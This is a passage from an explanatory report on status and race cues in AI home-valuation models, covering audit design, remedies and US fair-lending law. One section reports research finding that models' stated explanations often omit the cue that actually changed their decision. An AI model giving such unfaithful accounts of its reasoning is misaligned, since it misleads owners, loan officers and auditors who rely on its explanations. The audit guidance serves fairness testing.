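| Sunset sky, warm light in the windows | Changes only the presentation |
| Parked cars removed | Hides something that would leave anyway |
| Power lines removed | Hides a drawback that stays with the home |
| Pool, patio or new siding added | Adds something a buyer would pay for |

Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some of the added amenities could rationally make a house more attractive. A model isn't wrong to prefer a house with a pool, but a preference for a sunset is at best a judgment about the photograph. Because the edits were made together, the results can't show how much each one mattered.

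These experiments also asked models to make a choice, which can exaggerate a small preference. Someone who would pay $301,000 for one house and $300,000 for the other will choose the first every time. The home buyers in Lane, Seiler and Seiler's staging experiment liked the well-furnished house more but did not price it significantly higher, and models may behave similarly.

Cherep and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by having an image model even out the irrelevant features of both pictures before the models compared them. Three rounds worked better than one, but some preference for the edited pictures remained. The models also became more likely to change their answer when the order of the pictures was reversed, which would be expected if the pictures had become harder to tell apart.

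### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have asked a model for a house's market value while changing only its occupants, furnishings or listing text. The idea that the necklace effect carries over to homes is therefore an inference. In the existing tests, Salinas and colleagues varied a person's name but asked for advice, Cherep and colleagues varied the picture but asked for a choice, and Lee asked for a price but not of a home.

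The missing experiment would not be technically difficult. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a test of AI mortgage decisions, already uses a suitable design for testing the effect of the neighbourhood. It gives models the same applicant's finances but changes the racial make-up of the surrounding census tract, without stating the applicant's race. Asking for the home's value instead of a loan decision would make it a valuation test.

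The effect is probably smaller for homes than for the necklace. A gold-coloured chain in a photograph could be worth $5 or $5,000, while most three-bedroom houses on one street sell within a much narrower range. A valuation can also include comparable sales, and prices in the prompt seem to weaken the influence of other cues. In the experiment by Salinas and colleagues, a relevant number counteracted the effect of names, and an earlier price in the same conversation shrank the price gap between the necklace photographs.

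A chatbot user who uploads a few pictures without any sales data has much less protection against bias. Even then, good furniture is unlikely to make a model triple its valuation of a house, but a far smaller effect could still matter.

If a worn sofa lowered the estimate for a $300,000 home by 5%, or $15,000, a loan for 80% of the estimate would shrink by $12,000. The owner would probably not notice the error, because every method in Geerts and colleagues' comparison had a larger average error.

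## How to test a home-valuation model for status cues

An auditor could find out whether a worn sofa lowers a model's estimates by running a matched-input test on a few hundred homes.

Investigators have long tested people this way. In 2002, the economist Stephen Ross described matching a white and a minority tester on everything relevant to a transaction, then sending both to ask about housing. Samad and colleagues note that enforcement of the US law against racial steering has historically relied on such pairs. The tests of appraisers that Lilien describes used the same idea but produced only six pairs of valuations.

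No published toolkit appears to cover the whole procedure for testing home-valuation models. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers published most of the steps for use in tests of lending, hiring and pictures of people.

### Choosing what to change

The best cues to start with are those that leave with the seller, because they add nothing to the property's market value. For each home, the auditor could prepare these versions:

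| Version | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Plain furniture, nobody in the picture | The neutral starting point |
| The same room with a person in plain clothes | The effect of any person being there |
| Cheap or expensive furniture, in equally good condition | The effect of apparent wealth |
| Family pictures of a Black or a white family | The effect of apparent race |
| Grander or plainer wording, with the same facts | The effect of the listing's tone |

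Lee recommends including a version with a person who has no status signal, because one model's estimates for the necklace rose whenever somebody wore it. Without that version, an auditor could mistake the effect of a person's presence for the effect of an expensive suit.

The furnished versions should contain the same amount of furniture. Puja Bhattacharya and colleagues found in a study of 15,777 sales that staged homes sold for roughly 10% more than comparable unfurnished homes, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Staged homes sell for more than empty homes* (2026). Their online experiment suggests this is partly because furniture shows what a room is for. A model that values an empty room lower may therefore be predicting buyers' behaviour correctly. Comparing a cheap sofa with an expensive one in the same place avoids most of this problem.

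Wording needs similar care. "A residence for the discerning buyer" and "a home for a busy family" contain the same facts about the house. But "safe area" makes a claim about the location, so phrases like it belong in a test of location. Larsen (2026) reports in *The Fair Housing Question* that Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance warns that such phrases can act as proxies for protected groups.

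An auditor may also overlook a cue. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate the search for cues. A language model reads about 30 sample cases and suggests features that might affect a decision. The software then writes versions of the cases with and without each feature, discards features whose versions differ in other ways, and tests the rest on up to 2,500 cases. It stops testing a feature once the result is clear or unlikely to become clear, which reduces the number of queries by about a third. In tests on hiring, lending and university admissions, it found biases that earlier manual work had missed, such as those related to Spanish fluency and formal writing. The code is public, but it tests yes-or-no decisions, so an auditor would have to adapt it to prices.

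### Editing one thing at a time

The auditor needs to start with unaltered photographs. Real Estate News (2026) reported that nearly 11% of about 40,000 main listing photographs showed signs of digital alteration, mostly to the exterior or landscape. Since January 2026, California has required access to the original when a listing includes an altered photograph. According to Florida Realtors (2026), the rule covers changes to features such as neighbouring properties, but not ordinary corrections to lighting or cropping. The rule may give auditors some ready-made pairs of original and altered photographs, though many pairs will differ in more than one way.

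Editing software can affect a model's answer even when it changes nothing that a person would notice. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object from each picture, and to reproduce 500 pictures without changing anything. In one set-up, reproducing a picture changed a model's answer in 3.6% of cases, while removing an object changed it in 9.4%. An auditor should therefore put both versions of a room through the same editor, and measure the editor's own effect by comparing an original with a copy that the editor was told not to change.

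Many edits will fail. The same researchers rejected a picture if more than a fifth of its pixels changed, or if less than half of the changed area matched the intended object. Only 36% to 41% of the edited pictures passed these two checks and a third one. At that rate, an audit would need to start with about 480 to 550 homes to end up with 196. Even among the edits that passed, three people who judged a sample found that the intended object had been removed in only 93% of cases.

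An auditor should next check that the home looks the same size and in the same condition in every version. Each human rater should see only one version of each home and should not know what the test is about. *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (Yao, Ghorbany and colleagues, 2026) provides a five-point scale for exteriors, from 1 (uninhabitable) to 5 (recently remodelled). Seven people used it to rate 1,281 street-view photographs. On average, one person's ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the mean of the others', so an auditor should average several raters' scores. Interiors would need a separate scale.

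Small differences in apparent condition can change the estimate. If one point on the condition scale is worth 10% of the price, an edit that raises the average rating by 0.2 points could raise the estimate by 2% without any status effect.

The method in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) could be used to test the effect of family pictures. Chen, Huang and colleagues took 48 photographs of people at work and changed only the face, producing ten combinations of race and gender from each. The intended race and gender were visible in 97.9% of the edited photographs, and repeating part of the test with a different image editor gave similar results.

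The researchers also compared their results with those from an earlier set of ordinary photographs, where clothes and backgrounds varied too. When Gemini guessed salaries from these, its answers for Black people differed from its overall pattern about five times as much as they did with the controlled photographs. The two sets differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests how much an auditor could exaggerate the effect of race by using ordinary photographs of different families.

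### Asking for the price

The prompt should ask what the house is worth without mentioning the people in the picture. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) tried four older bias tests that ask about the person shown, for example whether she is a CEO or a secretary. GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. Neither model refused when the picture only accompanied an unrelated request, such as writing a story.

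The rest of the prompt should match what real users send, including comparable sales if the product supplies them. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that hiring models that looked fair in a simple test became biased when the prompt also described the company's culture or asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, so an auditor should look for shifts in both directions.

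Each query should start a new session, so that an earlier price cannot act as an anchor. A conventional automated valuation model normally returns the same figure every time, but a language model's answer can vary, so the auditor should repeat each query and average the results. The comparison for each home is then:

difference = log of the estimate with the cue − log of the estimate for the neutral version

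Suppose the cue lowers one estimate from $300,000 to $294,000 and another from $900,000 to $882,000. Both estimates fall by 2%, a log difference of about −0.02. If the test measured the change in dollars, the more expensive home would count three times as much.

### How many homes to test

The auditor first decides on the smallest shift worth detecting. A 2% shift is $6,000 on a $300,000 home. The number of homes then depends on how much the difference varies from one home to the next. If its standard deviation is 0.10 in log price:

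number of homes = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10 ÷ 0.02)² = 196

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the cue has no effect. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a true 2% shift, at 80%. Detecting a 1% shift would take 784 homes, and a 5% shift would take 32.

Testing more cues raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests four cues could divide the 5% significance level by four, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.50 and the number of homes needed to 279.

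The 0.10 is an assumption, and a pilot test should replace it with a measurement. It combines real differences in how the model treats each home with random variation between runs:

variance of the difference = variance between homes + 2 × variance between runs ÷ runs per version

Only the random part shrinks when the auditor repeats the queries. With standard deviations of 0.08 between homes and 0.12 between runs, the requirements would be:

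| Runs per version | Standard deviation of the difference | Homes needed | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 690 | 1,380 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 408 | 1,632 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 196 | 3,136 |
| 30 | 0.086 | 145 | 8,700 |

Repeating each query reduces the number of homes whose photographs need editing but increases the total number of queries. Since people have to check every edited photograph, eight runs on 196 homes may well cost less than one run on 690. Lee recommends at least 30 runs per version, which makes sense for a few objects but is more than a test of several hundred homes needs.

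### Interpreting the result

Suppose an audit of 196 homes finds that estimates are on average 0.030 lower in log price with cheap furniture than with expensive furniture (standard deviation 0.10).

standard error = 0.10 ÷ √196 ≈ 0.007

95% confidence interval = −0.030 ± 1.96 × 0.007, or −0.044 to −0.016

Cheap furniture therefore lowers the estimate by about 3%, and the data are consistent with anything from 1.6% to 4.3%. On a $300,000 home, 3% is $9,000.

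The interval does not include zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the raters also thought the homes with cheap furniture were in slightly worse condition, some of the 3% may come from the edits. When the model is used for a refinance, the rest of the difference is an error. For a tool that predicts what a listed home will sell for, the auditor would also have to find out whether buyers pay 3% less for homes with cheap furniture.

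If the average had instead been −0.004, the interval would run from −0.018 to 0.010. That would make an average reduction of 2% or more unlikely, though furniture could still have a smaller effect. An auditor who had decided in advance to accept average shifts below 2% could pass the model on this cue.

### Location, which buyers do pay for

An auditor cannot treat every effect of location as bias, because the same house is worth different amounts in different neighbourhoods. Two comparisons are useful, one with real homes and one with altered prompts.

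An auditor can compare similar homes on either side of a boundary where the residents' income or race changes but schools, taxes and transport do not. If the model values homes on the poorer side 8% lower but they sell for only 5% less, it exaggerates the market's discount by three percentage points. Veros's study of old redlining boundaries lacked this comparison with sale prices.

If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, this comparison needs about 175 sales on each side of the boundary to detect a three-point exaggeration, so an auditor would probably have to combine sales from several boundaries. Homes on the two sides may also differ in unrecorded ways. If the model matches the 5% discount exactly, the test cannot show how much of that discount comes from buyers' prejudice.

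Alternatively, the auditor can describe the same house twice and change only the neighbourhood. *Hidden in the Reasons* did this with 8,373 mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, replacing each area's figures with those of a mostly white area with similar income in the same metropolitan region. Three of the four models denied the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was for mostly Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones.

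Llama also gave insufficient collateral as a reason more often for those Hispanic areas (in 39.7% of cases where it denied both versions, compared with 25.4% for the other version). The collateral was the home, and the loan was the same share of its value in both versions. This suggests that the model discounted the home's value because of the neighbourhood, though the researchers never asked for a price. All four models were small, and their prompts lacked credit scores and other facts that lenders use, which may have made them rely more on the area.

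A test that changes the neighbourhood name of a house should also change the name on the comparable sales, while keeping their prices and features the same. Otherwise the model would be valuing a house in one area from sales in another, and a good appraiser would adjust for that difference. When the names match, the sale prices already reflect the location, so the name should have little further effect on the valuation.

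The area's name may still add legitimate information when there are only a few comparable sales. Suppose the comparables suggest $300,000, but homes like this one usually sell for $240,000 in one named area and $360,000 in the other. A model that gives the comparables 90% of the weight and the area's usual price 10% would estimate $294,000 and $306,000, a gap of about 4%. With more comparables, the model should give the area less weight. If that weight falls to 3%, the estimates become $298,200 and $301,800, a gap of 1.2%. A gap that stays at 4% however many good comparables the model receives would suggest that it is pricing the name itself.

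The name swap can isolate the model's response to a place, but only the boundary comparison can check that response against what buyers pay.

Location cues also overlap. *Assessing Sources of Bias* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2025), a poster from the National Fair Housing Alliance, proposes adding them one at a time. Its prompts for 800 listings begin without location or race, then add the ZIP code, then the surroundings, then race. The difference between successive results shows the effect of each addition. The poster applies this method to the tone of property descriptions, which hardly changed, but the same sequence would work for prices. The order can affect the results, though. If the model can already infer the surroundings from the ZIP code, adding them later will seem to make no difference.

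### What a reassuring average can hide

Refusals can make a biased model look fair. If a model declines to value the homes with worn furniture that it would have given its lowest estimates, those homes drop out and the remaining pairs show little difference. The auditor should report the refusal rate for each version and treat a gap between the rates as a finding. In one of their tests, Chen and colleagues had to discard 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because of refusals.

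Opposite effects on different homes can also cancel out in the average. In the sample-size example, the model's true response to the cue had a standard deviation of 0.08 between homes. Even if the average response were zero, about a third of the homes would gain or lose more than about 8% in estimated value. The auditor can detect such variation by comparing the spread of the differences with the spread expected from random variation between runs. Some of the excess may come from uneven editing, which the unchanged copies help to measure.

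Splitting the results by price band, neighbourhood and type of home may show who gains and who loses. The auditor should choose these groups in advance, because a search through enough groups will find a gap somewhere. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, changing the face in a photograph changed the salaries that models recommended, but the racial gaps shrank or reversed in some occupations, so an average across occupations could have hidden these differences.

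A model's explanation may not show what affected its estimate. In one test by Arcuschin and colleagues, a sentence giving an applicant's religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When that sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* examined whether eight models were more likely to mention an object when removing it had a larger effect. The correlation averaged 0.13 to 0.20 when the models explained before answering, and 0.26 to 0.30 when they explained afterwards.

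A model's explanations are worth testing even when its prices match, because owners and loan officers may act on them. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Mistral-7B denied the two versions of each application at nearly the same rate. But for the New York applications it denied in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons when the area was mostly Hispanic and 2.56 when it was mostly white. A valuation model could likewise give two homes the same price but say that only one is in a declining area.

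### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A developer who finds an effect should rerun the audit after trying a remedy and also check the model's accuracy on real sales. The accuracy check is needed because a model that valued every home at $300,000 would pass any matched-input test.

| Remedy | Best evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Masking or cropping | Models can judge a building's condition from a cropped picture | Other pictures or text may contain the same cue |
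| Instructions to ignore the cue | Smaller gaps in some models | Larger gaps in others |
| Structured condition data | Scores agree well with people's ratings | The scores may respond to the same cues |
| Changing the model's internal processing | Large reductions in hiring bias | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Human review | No direct test on status cues | Reviewers may trust the software or share its bias |

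**Masking and cropping** make the most sense for cues that carry no useful information. Yao and colleagues cropped street-view pictures to the building and asked models to rate its condition. The best model's ratings correlated at 0.78 with people's average rating, the same as a typical human rater's, so a model can judge condition without seeing the cars or the neighbours' houses. But cropping doesn't remove cues in the listing text.

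Instructing a model to avoid bias is easy but unreliable. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, telling Llama-3.1-8B to disregard the neighbourhood cut its average gap in denial rates from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but the same instruction raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 4.6 points. Telling Llama to act as a fair lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1 points. The study used a prompt format the models were not trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, they also found bias in larger commercial models whose prompts warned against it. A developer should test an instruction with the full prompt that customers will use.

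A model might rely on furniture because it lacks facts about the home, and structured condition data can supply those facts. One system rates the condition of the roof, windows and kitchen, and the valuation model receives those ratings instead of the photographs. According to Brown and Engler, one app already lets owners upload photographs when they apply to borrow against their home.

Yao and colleagues found that training on several hundred rated photographs raised the correlation between one model's ratings and people's from 0.78 to 0.83. However, agreement with people does not show that a rating is free of status effects, because status cues may have influenced the people too. The choice of rating also matters. In an MIT thesis, Xu (2025) had a vision-language model score photographs for condition and for aesthetic appeal, then used the scores in a hedonic model. Condition mostly describes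 the house, but a score for appeal could easily depend on the furniture. The auditor should run the matched-input test on the ratings as well as the final price.

**Changing the model's internal processing** has produced the largest measured reductions, though only in hiring. Karvonen and Marks recorded models' internal activity as they read about people of different races and genders. They calculated the average difference between the groups, then adjusted the activity along that direction to a neutral midpoint. The gap in interview rates typically fell below 1%, and it was always below 2.5%. General ability dropped by less than 0.5% for some models and by up to 3.7% for others. It is unknown whether the method would work for furniture, and a lender that uses a commercial chatbot could not apply it.

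**Human review** has the least direct support. Brown and Engler describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. A reviewer who sees the model's figure first may confirm it, as many appraisers do with a contract price they already know. Reviewers would do better to value the home before seeing the estimate. Review is probably most useful for facts the model cannot get from a photograph, such as whether the boiler works.

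## Law and regulation of automated valuation

Since 1 October 2025, a federal rule has required US mortgage lenders to control the quality of the software they use to value homes. Lenders must have procedures for complying with anti-discrimination law, but the rule does not specify how to test a model or how large a racial gap is acceptable. The federal government has begun to remove disparate impact from its regulations, which affects what those procedures must cover.

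### Which models and decisions the rule covers

Congress called for a rule on quality control for automated valuation models in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. Six agencies issued the rule in August 2024: the Federal Reserve, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration. They explained their reasons in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024).

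The rule applies to mortgage originators, mainly lenders and brokers, and to companies that turn mortgages into securities, such as Fannie Mae. It covers the models they use to value a borrower's main home when deciding whether to make or change a loan, waive an appraisal, or issue new securities.

| Use of a model | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A lender values a home for a new mortgage | Yes |
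| A lender decides whether to reduce a home equity credit line | Yes |
| Fannie Mae decides whether to waive an appraisal | Yes |
| A bank prepares an "evaluation", which some loans allow instead of an appraisal | Yes |
| A licensed appraiser consults a model during an appraisal | No |
| A lender checks a finished appraisal | No |
| A lender monitors the homes behind its existing loans | No |
| A lender values a holiday home | No |
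| A tax office assesses a home, or a website publishes an estimate | No |

The definition includes "any computerized model" that a lender uses for these purposes, so it would cover a language model. But the rule does not protect an owner who asks a chatbot for an asking price.

For appraisal waivers, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bears the responsibility. The lender submits only the contract price or its own estimate, and the company's model helps decide whether to accept that figure. Many commenters on the draft rule said lenders could not check these models, because the two companies do not share their data and tests.

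Some commenters wanted the rule to cover models that check finished appraisals, since such checks could help catch discriminatory appraisals. The agencies replied that the statute concerns models that determine a home's value, and that in these cases the appraisal has already determined it. The exclusion leaves a gap, because a biased model can make a biased appraisal look accurate.

### The five standards

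Lenders must adopt policies, practices, procedures and control systems designed to:

1. ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates;
2. guard against manipulated data;
3. try to prevent conflicts of interest;
4. include tests and reviews of randomly chosen estimates;
5. comply with applicable nondiscrimination laws.

Congress wrote the first four factors into the statute and let the agencies add any others they thought appropriate. The agencies chose to add nondiscrimination, so future regulators could remove it through a new rule, without an act of Congress.

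The rule sets no metric, threshold or compulsory test for any of the five. Each lender can design procedures to suit its size, business and the risks of its loans. The agencies argued that detailed requirements would go out of date as the technology changed, and would fit some lenders badly. Most commenters agreed, but a minority wanted standard tests or confidence scores. Several suggested an independent body to test models. The agencies did not require lenders to use one, but said they were free to do so.

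Because of this flexibility, two lenders could both have procedures that satisfy the rule and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model. For example, one might measure the direction of the model's errors and the other their size.

A lender without adequate procedures could also break the rule, even if all its estimates were fair. Careful procedures might satisfy the rule yet fail to detect bias in the lender's model, and discrimination law would still apply to that model's estimates.

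The six agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can all enforce the rule against the companies they oversee. One commenter feared that borrowers would also sue, because the CFPB was placing its version of the rule among its regulations under the Truth in Lending Act, which allows private lawsuits. The CFPB answered that its authority for the rule came from a different statute.

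### Objections to the nondiscrimination standard

The agencies received about 50 comments on the draft. Several opposed the nondiscrimination standard, largely on practical grounds. They argued that small banks and credit unions cannot see a vendor's data or methods, don't have the staff to test them, and make too few loans for a meaningful statistical test. Some might go back to appraisals, which cost more, particularly in rural areas. Opponents also said that the standard duplicated existing law and that documented bias in automated models was rare.

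The point about small numbers holds for an error audit. Suppose a bank makes 100 mortgages a year, 20 of them in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and its model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of three points, the bank would need about 109 sales in those neighbourhoods and 436 elsewhere, which would take more than five years to collect.

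A vendor with thousands of sales could run the same audit at once and share the results with every customer. A matched-input test doesn't depend on the bank's own loans. It can use any homes with suitable photographs or records, but the tester must be able to submit altered versions to the model. Several commenters wanted the legal duty to fall on vendors for reasons like these. The agencies replied that the statute applies to lenders, who remain responsible for what their vendors do. Lenders could make test results a condition of buying a model, though a small bank has little bargaining power.

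Supporters of the standard argued that models learn from data that reflect past discrimination, and that leaving race out of the inputs is not enough. One supporter wanted regulators to explain how to test for disparate impact and how to look for a less discriminatory model. Another asked regulators to release loan-level appraisal data for testing.

Some commenters argued that software reduces bias because it has no information about anyone's race. The agencies accepted that models might reduce human bias, since they leave less to individual discretion, but added that a biased model could do widespread harm because it values so many homes. Evidence that neighbourhood data and photographs can reveal race or wealth supports the agencies' caution.

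### Disparate impact in credit law

The rule does not list the "applicable nondiscrimination laws", so the standard changes whenever those laws do. The two main federal ones are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home sales, mortgages and appraisals. Both prohibit disparate treatment. According to the agencies' 2024 notice, the credit law also prohibits disparate treatment based on the race of people in the home's neighbourhood, so a lender could not deliberately mark down homes in Black areas and then argue that it had treated all applicants there alike.

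Until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the credit law, also recognised disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) quotes the regulation's "effects test", which dated from 1977. Under this test, a practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice as meeting a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful method could reasonably meet that need equally well.

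In a valuation case, a borrower might first show that a lender's model undervalues renovated homes more severely in Black neighbourhoods. The lender would answer that it needs to know what its collateral is worth. The borrower could then reply that a model that used renovation records would value the collateral at least as accurately, without the gap between neighbourhoods.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for such a test. A neutral input that stands in for race can still count as discrimination, but only if someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected trait.

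The CFPB's main argument is that the statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits but has no wording about the effects of a lender's conduct. Courts have relied on such wording in other laws. The original regulation took the effects test from congressional reports rather than the statute's text. The change also follows an April 2025 presidential order directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

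The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers who represent consumers, argues that the Supreme Court used similar "on the basis of" language when it recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971. Congress knew of that decision when it expanded the credit law in 1976. A Senate report from the time said that courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". Congress later amended the law several times without removing the effects test. The CFPB has a reasonable textual argument, but it is hard to reconcile with Congress's stated purpose.

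The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the change and adopted it as proposed. Most comments opposed it, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule. The Alliance says the rule increases the risk of lenders using harmful policies and algorithms. Two of the other plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, do statistical work on discrimination, so the rule may also cost them business. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the last written argument is due on 12 January 2027. The publication expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

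The statute did not change when the regulation did, and under *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A borrower can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under the credit law, but would have to persuade the court that the CFPB's reading of the law is wrong.

### Disparate impact in housing law

The Fair Housing Act gives mortgage borrowers a more secure basis for disparate-impact claims. In 2015 the Supreme Court held, in a Texas case about where to put subsidised housing, that the Act allows such claims, and no agency can overrule that decision.

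In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a regulation on how disparate-impact claims work under the Fair Housing Act. HUD replaced it in 2020, but a court blocked the new version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023. In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove the regulation and leave the standard for these claims to the courts. It argued that case law had developed since 2013, that courts no longer have to defer to HUD's interpretation, and that repeal would not change anyone's rights or obligations.

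The repeal was still a proposal on 10 August 2026, when HUD added a plan to remove disparate impact from separate rules for organisations that receive its funding. HUD reopened public comment for 60 days, but only on the new plan.

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), civil rights groups urged HUD to keep the regulation. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026) warns that repeal may narrow one of the few remaining ways to tackle structural barriers to stable, affordable housing. Repeal would not abolish disparate impact claims, as HUD says, but the regulation sets out what each side has to prove, and without it, courts in different parts of the country may apply different tests.

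Every state except Mississippi has some statute on credit discrimination, and the National Consumer Law Center describes those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may violate state law. Maryland wrote protections against discriminatory effects into its housing law in May 2026. In September, fourteen state attorneys general affirmed that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

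| Law | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Prohibited | Not recognised by Regulation B since 21 July 2026, and in dispute in court |
| Fair Housing Act | Prohibited | Recognised by the Supreme Court since 2015 |
| State laws | Generally prohibited | Depends on the state |

Mortgage lenders' procedures still need to address disparate impact because the Fair Housing Act applies to mortgages, but federal regulators are now much less likely to check that they do. State officials and private plaintiffs will probably bring most of the cases about unintended bias in valuation models.

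### What different kinds of evidence can prove

The most direct evidence of disparate treatment is a matched-input test that changes only apparent race. If a model values a house at $300,000 with pictures of a white family on the wall and $291,000 with pictures of a Black family, the house can't explain the difference. A lender could still say it didn't intend or know about the difference. The case against the lender would be stronger if it had received the test results and kept using the model.

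Intent is harder to prove when the input is neutral on its face, such as the average credit score in a neighbourhood. A test can show that using the score lowers estimates in Black neighbourhoods, but not why the developer included it. Proving the developer's reason would take internal emails, design documents or testimony.

Cues about wealth raise a different problem, because federal law does not generally protect people from discrimination for being poor. (The credit law does protect applicants whose income comes from public assistance.) A test showing that a worn sofa lowers an estimate by 5% is evidence of a bad valuation, but not by itself of illegal discrimination. For a disparate-impact claim, a borrower would also have to show that the error falls more heavily on a protected group. Suppose worn furniture appears in the photographs of 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants:

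average racial gap = 5% × (0.40 − 0.20) = 1%

A 1% gap in valuation is $3,000 on a $300,000 home. If errors had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an error audit would need nearly 1,600 sales in each group to detect a gap this small. A matched-input test could detect the 5% effect of worn furniture with 32 homes, and the lender's own files would show how often such furniture appears. Combining the two would also identify the cause, which a plaintiff would need because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a statistical disparity is not enough without a policy that causes it. A court might still consider 1% too small to matter.

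| Evidence | What it can help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only apparent race | Race affected the estimate | Whether anyone intended it |
| Changing only the furniture | That cue affected the estimate | Whether one racial group loses more |
| Error audit by neighbourhood | One group gets worse estimates | Which part of the model is responsible |
| Rebuilding the model with better data | A less harmful method would work | Whether the lender could reasonably have used it |
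| The developer's internal records | Why the model uses an input | How much the input changes estimates |
| The lender's written procedures | Whether it followed the 2025 rule | Whether its estimates are fair |

Rebuilt models are most useful when a lender defends its model as a business necessity. Smith and colleagues found that where extra data made a clear difference to tax assessments, it nearly always made them both more accurate and fairer. If the same held for a lender's model, the lender would struggle to justify keeping the older version.

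A disparate-impact claim suits errors from missing data better than it suits discrimination already present in sale prices. A borrower would find it much harder to challenge a model that accurately predicts prices lowered by buyers' prejudice, because a model that ignored the discount would predict sale prices less well. A defendant could also cite the Fair Housing Act's provision allowing appraisers to consider factors other than race and the other protected traits.

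HUD argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to balance outcomes by race, which can itself be illegal discrimination. A lender that raised its estimates only for Black applicants would run that risk. But a lender that found a racial gap could respond by adding renovation records to its model's data. It would then be treating every applicant by the same rule, and the records would correct errors for white owners too.

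### The government's case against Rocket

In October 2024, the Justice Department sued an appraiser, an appraisal management company and Rocket over a Black woman's application to refinance her Denver home. It alleged that the appraiser undervalued the home because of her race, and that Rocket cancelled the application after she complained. The suit concerns an appraisal by a person and alleges disparate treatment, so the changes to disparate impact do not directly affect it.

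Rocket says it should not be liable for an appraiser's valuation, because federal rules on appraisers' independence bar lenders from interfering with it. The argument has some force for appraisals, because lenders once pressured appraisers to support the loans they wanted to make. It would be weaker for software, since a lender chooses its valuation model and the 2025 rule makes the lender responsible for checking that model. Both sides said in August 2026 that they were willing to discuss a settlement, which would leave no ruling on whether a lender is liable.

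### Changes in appraisal policy

Federal policy on human appraisals has also changed direction. In 2021, the Biden administration created a task force on appraisal bias, which planned to publish more appraisal data, make low valuations easier to challenge, and add a nondiscrimination standard to the rule on automated models. The Trump administration ended the task force in 2025, but FHFA's appraisal statistics and the standard for automated models remain.

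An agreement between HUD and the Appraisal Foundation, the private body that sets standards and qualifications for US appraisers, has also ended. The agreement followed a complaint that the qualification rules kept people of color out of the profession, and in 2024 the foundation agreed to fund about $1.2 million in scholarships. Critics of the old rules pointed to the long supervised training that new appraisers need, which is hard to get without a contact in the business. Grodzicki and colleagues' finding about local experience suggests another reason to recruit more widely.

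In March 2026 a presidential order favoured the use of AI valuation tools. Industry commenters on the 2025 rule had already argued that these tools are cheaper and faster than appraisals and remove some personal judgement. Civil rights groups worry that adoption is outpacing oversight. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) calls 2025 "the year of institutional adoption and deregulation" for AI in housing. These general arguments do not establish whether a particular model is fair. The government could encourage the tools and also require vendors to publish test results.

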